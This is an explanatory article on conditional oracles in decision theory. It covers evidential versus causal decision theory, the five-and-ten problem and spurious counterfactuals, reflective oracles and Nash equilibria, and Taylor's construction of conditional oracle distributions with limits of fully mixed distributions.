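# Conditional oracles: how a decision-making agent can ask what would follow from each of its actions

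## An agent that has to predict itself

A conditional oracle is an imaginary device from decision theory, the study of how to choose well among actions. In the theory of computation, an oracle is a black box that answers questions a program could not compute the answers to. A conditional oracle compares conditional probabilities, so an agent can ask it whether success is more likely given one action than given another. Jessica Taylor (2018), in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, proposed the device to repair a defect in evidential decision theory, one of the two main theories of rational choice. When an agent predicts its own action with certainty, the theory does not define the value of the other actions it could have taken.

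### Two ways to value an action

An agent here is anything that selects one action from a set of available actions. It may be a person or a robot, but in most of this literature it is a short program. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable the outcome is if the agent takes the action. Under both theories, the agent should take an action with the highest expected utility. The theories differ in how they define "how probable the outcome is if the agent takes the action".

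Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads the phrase as a conditional probability. The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the share of A's probability that falls on cases where B also holds:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* attaches the usual proviso, that P(A) is not zero. Nearly everything below turns on that proviso. With it in place, EDT's expected utility for an action *a* is a sum over the possible outcomes *o*:

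EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Causal decision theory (CDT) puts a different probability in the same slot. Write "a > o" for the claim that *o* would come about if the agent were to do *a*. Then:

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(a > o) × U(o)

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) usually agree. Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, give the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. Her utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without studying and −2 for failing without studying. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. CDT uses the same numbers as long as studying is what raises her chance of passing.

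EDT and CDT disagree when an action is a sign of something it does not cause. The standard case is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put £1,000,000 in a closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the agent would also take an open box holding £1,000. Suppose, using Schwarz's figures, that the agent is 95% confident of finding the million if it takes only the closed box and 5% confident if it takes both. EDT then values taking the closed box alone at £950,000 and taking both at £51,000. CDT recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and the open box adds £1,000 whatever the closed box contains. Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years and have not settled it.

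### The agent as part of the world

Written this way, both theories look like procedures for listing the actions, computing a number for each, and taking the action with the largest number. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that such a procedure treats the outcome as a function of the action, as in a video game, where the player sits outside the game and is free to try any input. An agent inside its own world doesn't have such a function available, because its choice of action is itself a fact about that world and it only ever takes one action.

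To make this exact, researchers write the world as a program and the agent as a smaller program inside it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses a world program that runs the agent, then pays $20 if the agent outputs 0 and $15 otherwise. The agent may have the world program's complete source code, which includes its own. This creates no paradox, because a standard theorem of computability shows how to write programs that contain their own source code.

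Suppose the agent is a perfect Bayesian reasoner. It assigns a probability to every claim and revises these probabilities by conditioning on evidence. Probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1, including truths about what a given deterministic program outputs. So, as Demski and Garrabrant observe, a Bayesian agent that knows its own source code should already know its action.

### The five-and-ten problem

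The five-and-ten problem is the simplest decision that goes wrong for this reason. A $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table. The agent may take one of them and cares only about money. Taylor describes the problem as a frequent topic at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation where several of the people in this report worked. Demski and Garrabrant cite a 2013 piece by Benja Fallenstein for it.

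Suppose the agent follows EDT and assigns probability 1 to taking the $5. Taking the $5 has expected utility 5, since the agent is certain to receive $5. To evaluate taking the $10, it needs the probability of each outcome given that it takes the $10. But it assigns probability 0 to taking the $10, and therefore also to taking the $10 and receiving $10. The conditional probability of receiving $10 is then 0/0, which is undefined.

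An agent that is certain it will take the $5 must still assign some value *v* to taking the $10 before it can return an action. If *v* is above 5, the agent takes the $10, and its certainty was mistaken. If *v* is below 5, it takes the $5 and receives $5, as it predicted. Every belief that anyone could check is then accurate, but the agent never tests its low value for the $10 because it never takes the $10. An agent could also be certain of taking the $10 and assign an absurdly low value to the $5. That agent ends up with the right bill, but its value for the $5 is no better founded.

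Demski and Garrabrant call a low valuation of this kind, which rates an action as bad for reasons unrelated to the action, a *spurious counterfactual*. They note that people also hold such valuations without harm. Someone asked what would happen if they took the $5 might answer that they would have to be blind. This answer is silly, but it is about the worse option, so they still take the $10. The formal agent can get stuck with a silly answer about the better option.

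One could object that no real agent is ever quite certain of what it will do, and in the bare problem a little doubt is enough to prevent the bad outcome. If the agent assigns a small probability ε to taking the $10, then the probability of taking it and receiving $10 is also ε. The conditional probability of receiving $10 if it takes the $10 is therefore ε/ε = 1, and taking the $10 is worth 10, however small ε is. Taylor noticed that the bad outcome is extremely unstable because any doubt at all removes it, and her construction grew out of that observation.

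Uncertainty about its own action helps an agent less when the reason for an unusual action has consequences of its own. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that will almost certainly take the worse action and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking the better action, the agent is damaged and would pay a good deal to be reset. In the example of the two bills, if a reset costs $8, taking the $10 bill is worth only $2. The conditional probability is now well defined, but it is useless for the decision because it reflects what cosmic rays do to the agent rather than what the $10 bill would do for it. Some designs force the agent to try each action at random now and then, so that its estimates for unlikely actions come from experience, but this causes other problems.

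Another reply is that the question shouldn't come up. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that an agent has no degrees of belief about which action it will take while it is making up its mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Joyce answered that a deliberating agent may sensibly assign such probabilities, and that CDT doesn't need them anyway. EDT does need them, at least when conditional probability is defined as a ratio, because the probability of the act is the denominator. If Levi is right, EDT as stated above can't assign expected utilities to the agent's actions.

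The problem interests Demski and Garrabrant because the standard definitions fail even though everything about the world is known and the right answer is obvious. They do not present it as a prediction that intelligent machines will get a choice between two banknotes wrong.

### The same failure with proofs

The trouble does not depend on probabilities. Replace the Bayesian agent with one that searches for formal proofs about what each action leads to and takes the action with the better proven payoff. If such an agent can prove that it will take the $5, then it can prove anything at all about taking the $10, because in classical logic a false statement implies every statement. "If I take the $10, I get $0" becomes a theorem. Vladimir Slepnev, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Fallenstein with first seeing that such proofs are a danger to agents of this design.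 (UDT is updateless decision theory, a rival to both EDT and CDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy in advance.)

Löb's theorem shows that the agent can take the $5 without first having an independent reason to. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Demski and Garrabrant apply it to an agent that takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 pays more, and takes the $10 otherwise. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

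1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent's search finds the proof.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the world pays $5. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the $10 and a false condition implies anything.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can carry out this very reasoning.
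5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The argument looks circular but is valid, though it depends on the agent's design. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they built in the asymmetry by making the $5 the action that follows a successful search and the $10 the default. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, traces the weak point more exactly to the step from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find that proof", for an agent that acts on the first proof it finds about each action. That step requires the agent to know a good deal about the order in which it searches. Without some such restriction, the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

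A known patch is called "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first looks for a proof that it will *not* take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action at once. If the formal system proves only truths, no such proof can exist, so the agent never reaches the spurious proof. Benson-Tilsen shows that for a simple class of proof-searching agents that know their search order, this strategy or its equivalent is the only one that guarantees the best result. He objects that the agent protects itself by undermining its own self-knowledge. He also doubts that the strategy carries over to probabilities, where a rule of taking any action that has probability 0 might only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

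The spurious value can also be high. Soares and Fallenstein consider a procedure that checks outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action it can prove leads to the outcome it is checking. They ask it to advise a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where "High" yields a value of 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. The program provably never outputs "Medium", and the procedure can prove any value for an action that provably never happens. It can therefore prove that "Medium" would yield 3, and may recommend it over "High".

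### A model that contains the modeller

So far we have given the agent its self-prediction without explaining where it would get one. A fully Bayesian version of EDT would construct every possible world, work out what happens in each, and then keep the worlds in which it takes a given action. Taylor points out that every one of those worlds contains a running copy of the same EDT program. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent runs the world program to determine what it pays. The world program runs a copy of the agent to determine which bill it takes. To decide, that copy runs the world program again, and this repeats forever, so no level ever returns an answer to the level above.

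More computing power does not prevent this loop. Fallenstein and colleagues describe it between two players with unlimited computing power. Each player runs the other's source code to predict its action, and neither finishes.

The regress could stop if the agent were given a prediction of its own behaviour and, after using that prediction to decide, acted as predicted. Mathematicians call such a prediction a fixed point. The agent need not simulate itself any further, because the simulation would only produce the same prediction. Reflective oracles, the subject of the 2015 paper, supply fixed points of this kind.

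In the five-and-ten problem, though, fixed points are easy to get and don't ensure a good choice. "I take the $5, and the $10 would be worth nothing" is a fixed point, and so is "I take the $10, and the $5 would be worth nothing." Taylor considers an EDT agent with a reflective oracle that returns arbitrary results for events of probability 0, and she finds that both are possible. The oracle ends the regress, but conditioning on an action of probability 0 still gives 0/0.

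### How causal decision theory gets out, and what it pays

CDT overcomes both obstacles in the five-and-ten problem. Soares and Fallenstein describe the standard procedure, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent represents the world as a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. It finds the node for its action, cuts every arrow leading into that node, sets the node to the action under consideration, and follows the arrows leading out. In terms of programs, the agent replaces the world program, which runs the agent, with a version that takes the action as an input. That version pays 10 for the input "$10" and 5 for "$5", so the agent takes the $10.

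The procedure never divides by the probability of the act, so 0/0 doesn't arise. The regress also stops, because the intervention sets the action directly. Each of these altered worlds still contains a copy of the agent, but the copy's output is discarded. If the copy has no other effect on the world, the model can leave it out. Taylor limits the claim to problems with one agent and no predictors. If a predictor runs its own copy of the agent and acts on the result, cutting the arrow into the agent's action leaves that second copy connected to the payoff, so the regress returns.

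This procedure has a drawback when the agent is deterministic. Suppose its circuits always lead it to take the $10. In CDT's counterfactual for the $5, the circuits still compute "take the $10", but the agent takes the $5, so some physical law has failed between the computation and the action. Taylor worries that a broken law could have important consequences besides the choice of banknote, and an agent that took its model seriously would have to count them. Philosophers know a more general form of this problem, in which a different choice under deterministic laws requires either a violated law or a different beginning of the universe. As Schwarz reports in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, many think that either concession is a problem for CDT. Dmitri Gallow argued in 2023 that a causal theory can avoid both, but Schwarz is not convinced.

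Soares and Fallenstein also object that it is unclear where in the model to intervene. A sufficiently detailed model of a robot contains transistors but no node labelled "action", and a model coarse enough to have one may leave out facts that matter, such as which computations would overheat the machine. EDT requires no intervention, only probabilities over how the world might be. This is a good part of its appeal and a reason to try to fix it rather than abandon it.

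A fix has to meet two requirements. First, the agent's prediction of itself must be consistent, meaning that when the agent chooses based on the prediction, it makes the predicted choice. Second, every available action must have a defined and sensible value, even an action the agent is certain not to take, so the value assigned to taking the $10 must reflect what taking it would bring. The agent that is sure it will take the $5 and values taking the $10 at zero meets the first requirement but not the second.

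## Oracles that answer questions about their own users, 2015

A reflective oracle gives an agent a prediction of its own behaviour that stays true when the agent acts on it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano designed it for a problem in game theory. They wanted players to be ordinary programs inside the world that could reason about each other, and they began with a game in which this looks impossible.

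### Matching Pennies between two programs

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If the first plays heads, the second can predict this and will play tails. But the first can predict that too, and would rather play tails. For any pair of choices, one player would do better by switching, so the two programs cannot both predict correctly and both play well.

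Simulation leads to the endless regress described in the previous section. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the economist Ken Binmore, who wrote in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the game.

Giving both players a halting oracle, a black box that determines whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, would not in general let them predict each other. A player with this oracle can predict any ordinary program, but it has no general way to predict programs that use a halting oracle, and its opponent is such a program. A stronger oracle that covered those programs would fail in the same way once both players had it.

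Classical game theory avoids the difficulty by letting players randomise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The only Nash equilibrium of Matching Pennies is for both players to choose heads with probability 0.5. Fallenstein and colleagues accept this answer but object that game theory must list all the players and treat them as special objects, although real players are physical objects, just as rocks and clouds are. Their paper removes the need for this list by moving the randomness into the oracle.

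### What a reflective oracle must answer

The programs here may flip coins and may query an oracle O. A query consists of a program M and a threshold p, and asks roughly whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself query O. The oracle is reflective if it obeys these rules for every query about a program that stops with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1:

- If M returns 1 with probability above p, then O(M, p) = 1.
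- If M returns 1 with probability below p, then O(M, p) = 0.
- If M returns 1 with probability exactly p, then O(M, p) may be 0 or 1, at random, with any odds.

Separate calls to the oracle are independent, even when they repeat the same query.

The third rule is what saves the oracle from paradox. Consider a program that asks what it will return and then returns the opposite:

M = 1 − O(M, 0.5)

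Let *x* be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If *x* is above 0.5, M returns 1 less than half the time, so the oracle must always answer 0, which would make *x* zero. If *x* is below 0.5, the oracle must always answer 1, which would make *x* one. Only *x* = 0.5 is consistent, because M then returns 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle may answer at random. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), the same holds for every reflective oracle.

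By querying the oracle with different thresholds, a program can estimate any program's probability to any desired precision. It can never determine the exact value, because the oracle's answer may be random when the threshold equals the probability. A cleverer liar program therefore can't compute its own probability exactly and then contradict it.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle obeys these rules for all programs at once. Their proof can be described using a table that lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query and the probability that each program returns 1. Most such tables are inconsistent, so they need revising. A revision changes the probability for a query to 1 if the program's listed probability is above the threshold, to 0 if it is below, and to anything from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. It also updates each program's probability by looking one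 step ahead. If the program's first step is a fair coin flip, for instance, its new probability is the average of the listed probabilities for the two ways it could continue. A table that counts as a revision of itself describes a reflective oracle.

An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists. The theorem requires that every table have at least one permitted revision, and that any average of two permitted revisions and any limit of permitted revisions also be permitted. Without the freedom at equality, the answer would jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and the liar program would have no consistent entry.

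The proof also covers programs that may run forever. The oracle treats such a program as if it returned 1 with some definite probability, which must lie between the probability that it really returns 1 and the probability that it does not return 0. If a program returns 1 in 30% of runs, returns 0 in 50% and never stops in the rest, the assigned probability can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. For a program that never stops, it can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

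### A causal agent that makes one query

With a reflective oracle, Fallenstein and colleagues could write a CDT agent as a very short program. Their example uses the world program from the previous section, here called W, which runs the agent A and pays $20 if A returns 0 and $15 otherwise. The agent also has a counterfactual world program, W(a), which takes an action as input instead of running the agent, so W(0) pays $20 and W(1) pays $15.

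Utilities must lie between 0 and 1, so let an outcome's utility *u* be its dollars divided by 20. The agent should compare the expected utilities of W(1) and W(0). It can't safely do this by running them many times, because the world may contain other agents that are doing the same thing. Instead, the paper defines a comparison machine E, which returns 1 with probability

(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2

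The difference between two utilities lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving the sum turns it into a probability. The result is above 0.5 if action 1 is better and below 0.5 if action 0 is better. In the example it is (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375.

The whole agent is then

A = O(E, 1/2)

Since 0.375 is below 0.5, the oracle must answer 0, so the agent takes action 0 and receives $20. The agent submits E's code to the oracle without running E, so it always stops after one query, and other programs can include it without risking an endless loop. The paper proves that this agent maximises expected utility exactly when the oracle answers the query (E, 1/2) reflectively. An agent with more actions can compare two of them, compare the better one with a third, and so on.

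### Why these agents play Nash equilibria

The same construction works when the world contains several agents. Each agent *i* gets its own comparison machine, which varies that agent's action and runs the other agents unchanged. The agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on all of their queries (Theorem 4.1 of the paper).

A reflective answer to an agent's query gives that agent a best action against what the others actually do, and lets it randomise only when its two actions are equally good. When this holds for every agent, none can gain by changing only its own behaviour, so their behaviour is a Nash equilibrium.

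One can check this by hand in Matching Pennies. Let action 1 be heads, and let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player wins with probability *q* if it plays heads and 1 − *q* if it plays tails, so its comparison machine returns 1 with probability (q − (1 − q) + 1) / 2 = q. The second player's machine returns 1 with probability 1 − *p*. If *q* is above 0.5, the oracle must make the first player choose heads. Then 1 − *p* is 0, so the second player must choose tails, which makes *q* 0 and contradicts the assumption. A *q* below 0.5 leads to a similar contradiction, so *q* must be 0.5, and *p* must be 0.5 for similar reasons. The game is in effect the liar program divided between two players. All the randomness in their play comes from the oracle.

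According to Taylor's announcement of a draft of the paper, *probabilistic oracle machines and nash equilibria*, Christiano suggested this variant of the oracle, and Taylor first argued for the equivalence in a comment. The equivalence holds in both directions. For every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. For certain finite sets of queries, the oracle can be built from a game. Each query (M, p) is represented by a player who receives a payoff of *p* for choosing 0 and an average payoff equal to M's probability of returning 1 for choosing 1. Extra players represent repeated calls to the oracle. Any method for finding Nash equilibria can then be used to find the oracle's answers.

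Many games have more than one equilibrium, and reflectivity does not determine which one the players reach. Two drivers who meet on a road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Which side they take depends on the reflective oracle, and they coordinate only because they consult the same one. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to see how real players would come to satisfy it.

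Fallenstein and colleagues compare their condition with *self-ratification*, an idea they take from James Joyce and Allan Gibbard. An action is self-ratifying if it still has the best causal consequences after the agent accounts for the evidence that choosing it provides. In Matching Pennies against an accurate predictor, flipping a coin passes this test, but playing heads fails because it is evidence that the opponent will play tails.

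### The counterfactuals come from outside

The CDT agent can solve the five-and-ten problem if someone gives it the right W(a), but the oracle does nothing to ensure that W(a) is right. The paper requires only that W(a) agree with the real world about the action the agent actually takes, and a wrong W(a) can meet that condition.

Suppose, in the $20 and $15 example, that W(1) still pays $15 but W(0) pays nothing. The comparison machine now returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 0 + 1) / 2 = 0.875, so the oracle must answer 1. The agent takes action 1 and receives $15, as its model predicted. The oracle is reflective and the agent maximises expected utility according to W(a), but because of a spurious counterfactual it receives $5 less than action 0 would have paid. A human designer would not write this W(a), because they can see where the agent's output enters the world program, but CDT depends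 on that judgement and EDT was supposed to make it unnecessary.

An EDT agent would need only W and some conditional probabilities. A reflective oracle does not take conditional questions, so the agent has to construct them from ordinary ones. Fallenstein's *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* describes a way to do this when predicting a sequence of bits. The program under study takes all the bits so far as input and outputs only the next one, so an ordinary query about it gives the next bit's conditional probability. This works because the program specifies what follows every history, including histories that never occur. If the input is an action instead of a history, such a program is W(a) again, which someone still has to write.

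The other method is to run the world repeatedly and discard the runs in which the agent did something else. In the five-and-ten problem, let utility be dollars divided by 10, so that the $10 is worth 1 and the $5 is worth 0.5. Define a program C10 that runs W and checks which bill the agent took. If it was the $10, C10 returns 1 with probability equal to the utility received. If it was the $5, C10 starts again. Define C5 in the same way for the $5. The agent asks the oracle which of the two is likelier to return 1, and takes the corresponding bill. (One query is enough. It concerns a program that flips a fair coin, then either returns C10's output or the opposite of C5's.)

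Let *x* be the probability that the agent takes the $10, and *v* the probability that the oracle assigns to C10 returning 1. With probability *x* the first run counts and C10 returns 1. Otherwise C10 is back where it started. So

v = x × 1 + (1 − x) × v

If *x* is even slightly above zero, the only solution is *v* = 1, which is the correct value. If *x* is zero, the equation reduces to *v* = *v*, which any number satisfies. In that case C10 never stops, and the oracle may treat it as returning 1 with any probability.

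This leaves exactly two consistent outcomes. In one, the agent always takes the $5, C5 has its correct value of 0.5, and the oracle gives C10 an arbitrary value no higher than 0.5. In the other, the agent always takes the $10, C10 has its correct value, and the oracle gives C5 an arbitrary value. The agent cannot take each bill some of the time, because then both values would be correct, the oracle would have to favour the $10, and the agent would always take it.

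Taylor expected arbitrary results of this kind in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, but said she had not checked. A proof by Wyeth and colleagues, about programs that sample the next symbol of a sequence, supports her expectation. When the sequence so far has probability 0, the sampling program may never stop, and the oracle completes its output "in some arbitrary way". This is harmless for their purposes, since a wrong prediction after an impossible history doesn't change the probability of any history. But it is a serious problem for an EDT agent, because a wrong value for an action can be the reason the action has probability 0. Agents based on universal induction avoid exact zeros, since their prior gives every finite history positive probability, but Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, leaves open what happens when an action's probability gets very close to zero.

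### First attempts at a repair

The equation for *v* suggests a remedy, which is to keep *x* from ever being exactly zero. Game theory already had a similar concept, the *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium*, in which the players' strategies are the limit of equilibria in games where everyone has a small chance of making a mistake, as that chance shrinks to zero. At a workshop in May 2015, Taylor and five others tried to apply the idea to reflective oracles. Their *MIRIx Stanford report* describes adding a little noise to every oracle call, finding a reflective oracle for the noisy programs, and then letting the noise go to zero.

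The group also wanted an evidential version of game theory, in which each player treats its own action as evidence about what the others do. Here too they used small probabilities to keep the conditionals defined. Their test case was the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The agents of the 2015 paper always defect, even against exact copies of themselves, but the workshop's definition allowed mutual cooperation. If there is a small probability that both players defect, and otherwise both cooperate, then one player's defection implies the other's. Each player therefore expects to do better by cooperating, and this remains true as the probability of defection shrinks.

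The definition was far too permissive because, as a reader pointed out, the sliver can be arranged to suit almost any outcome. An action can be discouraged simply by pairing it with a response by the other player that makes it no better than the proposed outcome. The report's author agreed that the definition was probably wrong, offered a second, then decided that one seemed wrong too. In the five-and-ten problem, small probabilities fix the value of an untaken action because the bill alone determines the payoff. With a second player, the value also depends on what that player does in the rare cases where the action occurs, which the definition did not specify.

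Another obstacle was that the oracle answered each call independently. If two copies of an agent make separate calls, one copy's random choice carries no information about the other's, so conditioning on an action gives the same result as intervening on it. The workshop participants therefore considered drawing one deterministic oracle from a probability distribution and using it for everyone, so that two copies making the same query would always get the same answer. But they were still using causal counterfactuals, which ignore the link between an agent's action and the actions of others, and they ran out of time before they found a replacement.

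Taylor's *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* also has everyone share one randomly drawn oracle, because an average of two reflective oracles need not be reflective. In the five-and-ten problem, averaging the oracle that leads to the $5 with the one that leads to the $10 gives an agent that takes each bill half the time, which no reflective oracle permits. Because averaging can fail in this way, the resulting oracle can jump abruptly when the agents' policies change, which makes the effect of the change hard to analyse. In a correlated equilibrium, players may coordinate through a shared random signal, and any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. Taylor's version imitates these equilibria, and a query can be about the distribution of oracles conditional on the answer to that same query.

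## The conditional oracle, 2018: definition and proof of existence

In the five-and-ten problem, the value of taking the $10 is undefined only when the agent gives that action a probability of exactly zero. Mathematicians usually define such a value as a limit, in this case what the expected payoff approaches as the probability shrinks towards zero. Taylor's construction in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* uses limits this way to answer questions about actions the agent is certain not to take.

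Taylor needed answers that remain correct after the agent acts on them. Writing the limit into the agent's calculation is not enough, because an agent certain of taking the $5 would then take the $10 and make its prediction false. She separates the behaviour a question is about from the answers to it, defines when the answers fit the behaviour, and proves that some set of answers fits the behaviour it produces.

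### A question about four programs

Taylor starts with a finite set of programs, M. Each program in M always stops and returns 0 or 1. It may flip coins, and it may query the oracle, but only about programs in M. A *conditional oracle* is a function O that takes any four programs from M, in order, and returns 0 or 1. The query O(m1, n1, m2, n2) asks which of these two probabilities is greater:

P(m1 returns 1 | n1 returns 1) or P(m2 returns 1 | n2 returns 1)

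An answer of 1 means the one on the left, and 0 means the one on the right.

The five-and-ten problem needs three programs. The world program W runs the agent and returns 1 with probability equal to the utility the agent receives. As before, the $10 counts as 1 and the $5 as 0.5. Program T returns 1 if the agent takes the $10, and program F returns 1 if it takes the $5. Taylor's agent submits the query O(W, T, W, F), which compares the probability that W returns 1 given that the agent takes the $10 with the probability that W returns 1 given that the agent takes the $5. The agent takes the $10 if the answer is 1. Taylor calls this decision rule COEDT.

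Each of the four places in a query can hold any of the three programs, so there are 3^4 = 81 possible queries. A conditional oracle gives one of two answers to each query, so there are 2^81 conditional oracles, or about 2.4 × 10^24. Each one is a table of answers, and nearly all of these tables contain errors. The proof relies on there being finitely many conditional oracles.

The 2015 type of query is a special case. Let C be a program that always returns 1, and let G be a program that flips a fair coin and returns 1 on heads. Conditioning on C changes nothing, so O(m, C, G, C) tests whether program m returns 1 with probability above 0.5. Each other threshold needs a separate program that flips a coin with a different bias, so a finite M allows only finitely many thresholds.

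### One draw for every program

A *conditional oracle distribution* (COD) assigns a probability to every conditional oracle. A single random draw from the COD picks the oracle that every program in the problem uses throughout, so two programs that submit the same query always get the same answer. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), by contrast, a reflective oracle makes a new random choice at each call, as in 2015.

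Conditional queries would be useless to the agent without the shared draw. W contains its own copy of the agent, and T runs the agent separately. If each run made an independent call and took the $10 with probability *x*, the result of T would carry no information about the copy inside W. W would return 1 with probability *x* + (1 − *x*)/2 given that T returns 1, and with the same probability given that F returns 1. If *x* were 0.5, both probabilities would be 0.75. When all the runs share an oracle, the copy inside W takes the same bill as the agent that T runs, so the two probabilities are 1 and 0.5, as they should be.

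A shared oracle is deterministic once the draw has picked it, so it can't be accurate about every program by itself. Consider a conditional version of the liar program:

Z = 1 − O(Z, C, G, C)

Z queries the oracle about whether Z returns 1 more than half the time, then returns the opposite of the answer. With any one oracle, Z returns 1 every time or 0 every time, and the oracle's answer is wrong. But if the COD gives a total probability of one half to oracles that answer 1 and one half to oracles that answer 0, then Z returns 1 exactly half the time across the whole distribution, and neither answer is wrong. Queries are about the COD, so accuracy is a property of the COD as a whole and not of the individual oracles in it.

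Taylor had already used a shared draw in *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles*, but to avoid liar paradoxes, that definition does not allow a query to depend on how likely its own answers are. This excludes the agent's query, O(W, T, W, F), because T returns 1 exactly when the answer to that same query is 1. Taylor's definition also tests an answer only if the oracle gives it with positive probability. It never tests an answer that would lead to an untaken action, so it does not help with the five-and-ten problem.

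### When answers fit a distribution

Let Q be the COD that the questions are about, and let Q′ be a COD that supplies answers to them. Write P_Q(m1 and n1) for the probability that m1 and n1 both return 1 when they run with an oracle from Q. Taylor says that Q *weakly leads to* Q′ if these two rules hold for every choice of four programs from M:

- If P_Q(m1 and n1) × P_Q(n2) > P_Q(m2 and n2) × P_Q(n1), then an oracle from Q′ answers O(m1, n1, m2, n2) = 1 with probability 1.
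- If P_Q(m1 and n1) × P_Q(n2) < P_Q(m2 and n2) × P_Q(n1), then an oracle from Q′ answers O(m1, n1, m2, n2) = 0 with probability 1.

If the two products are equal, Q′ may answer 0, 1 or any random mixture.

These products come from comparing conditional probabilities. By definition, P(m1 | n1) is P_Q(m1 and n1) / P_Q(n1), and P(m2 | n2) is P_Q(m2 and n2) / P_Q(n2). If n1 and n2 both have positive probability, multiplying both fractions by P_Q(n1) × P_Q(n2) removes the denominators without changing how the two sides compare.

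The products are defined even when the fractions are not. If n1 has probability zero, then m1 and n1 can't both return 1, so P_Q(m1 and n1) is also zero. Both products are then zero, because the left one has P_Q(m1 and n1) as a factor and the right one has P_Q(n1). Neither rule applies in this case, so Q′ may give any answer. The same happens if n2 has probability zero. The definition therefore treats an undefined conditional probability the same way as a tie.

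In the five-and-ten problem, let *x* be the probability that the agent takes the $10. The left product is *x* × (1 − *x*), because W always returns 1 when the agent takes the $10. The right product is half as large, because W returns 1 only half the time when the agent takes the $5. For any *x* strictly between 0 and 1, the left product is greater, so Q′ must answer 1. But at *x* = 0 both products are 0. A COD whose oracles always answer 0 to this query can therefore weakly lead to itself, provided it answers the other queries correctly. The agent then always takes the $5, which is the bad outcome that Taylor wanted to exclude.

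### Filling the gaps with limits

A COD is *fully mixed* if it gives every conditional oracle a positive probability. Fully mixed CODs exist because the number of oracles is finite. The simplest one gives each of the 2^81 oracles the same probability. Under a fully mixed COD, a program has a positive probability of returning 1 if at least one oracle would make it return 1. Every question that conditions on such programs is therefore well defined.

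Taylor's stricter relation trusts the weak rules only where the COD is fully mixed, and uses limits everywhere else. Given a COD Q, the set StepClosure(Q) contains a COD Q′ if there are two infinite sequences, Q_1, Q_2, … and Q′_1, Q′_2, …, with these properties:

1. Every Q_k is fully mixed.
2. Every Q_k weakly leads to the corresponding Q′_k.
3. The CODs Q_k approach Q.
4. The CODs Q′_k approach Q′.

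In other words, Q′ must be the limit of correct answers about fully mixed distributions that approach Q. Formally, Taylor takes all pairs in which a fully mixed COD weakly leads to another COD, and adds the limits of those pairs. She compares the result to the trembling-hand equilibrium.

A small example shows what the limits achieve. Besides C, which always returns 1, let M contain four other programs:

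- L returns 1 with probability 1/4.
- H returns 1 with probability 3/4.
- R returns the oracle's answer to O(L, C, H, C), which asks whether L is likelier than H to return 1. The correct answer is 0, so R returns 1 only if the oracle gets this question wrong.
- S returns the oracle's answer to O(C, C, C, C), which compares a certainty with itself. This is a tie, so either answer is acceptable.

If a COD never gets R's question wrong, R returns 1 with probability zero, just as the untaken action has probability zero in the five-and-ten problem. The query O(R, R, L, C) means "given that R returns 1, is the probability that R returns 1 greater than 1/4?" The answer should clearly be 1 (yes), but the weak rules permit either answer because both products are zero. Under a fully mixed COD, R returns 1 with some small probability *r* above zero. The products are then *r* and *r*/4, so the answer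 must be 1. This holds for every fully mixed COD in the sequence, however small *r* becomes, so it also holds in the limit.

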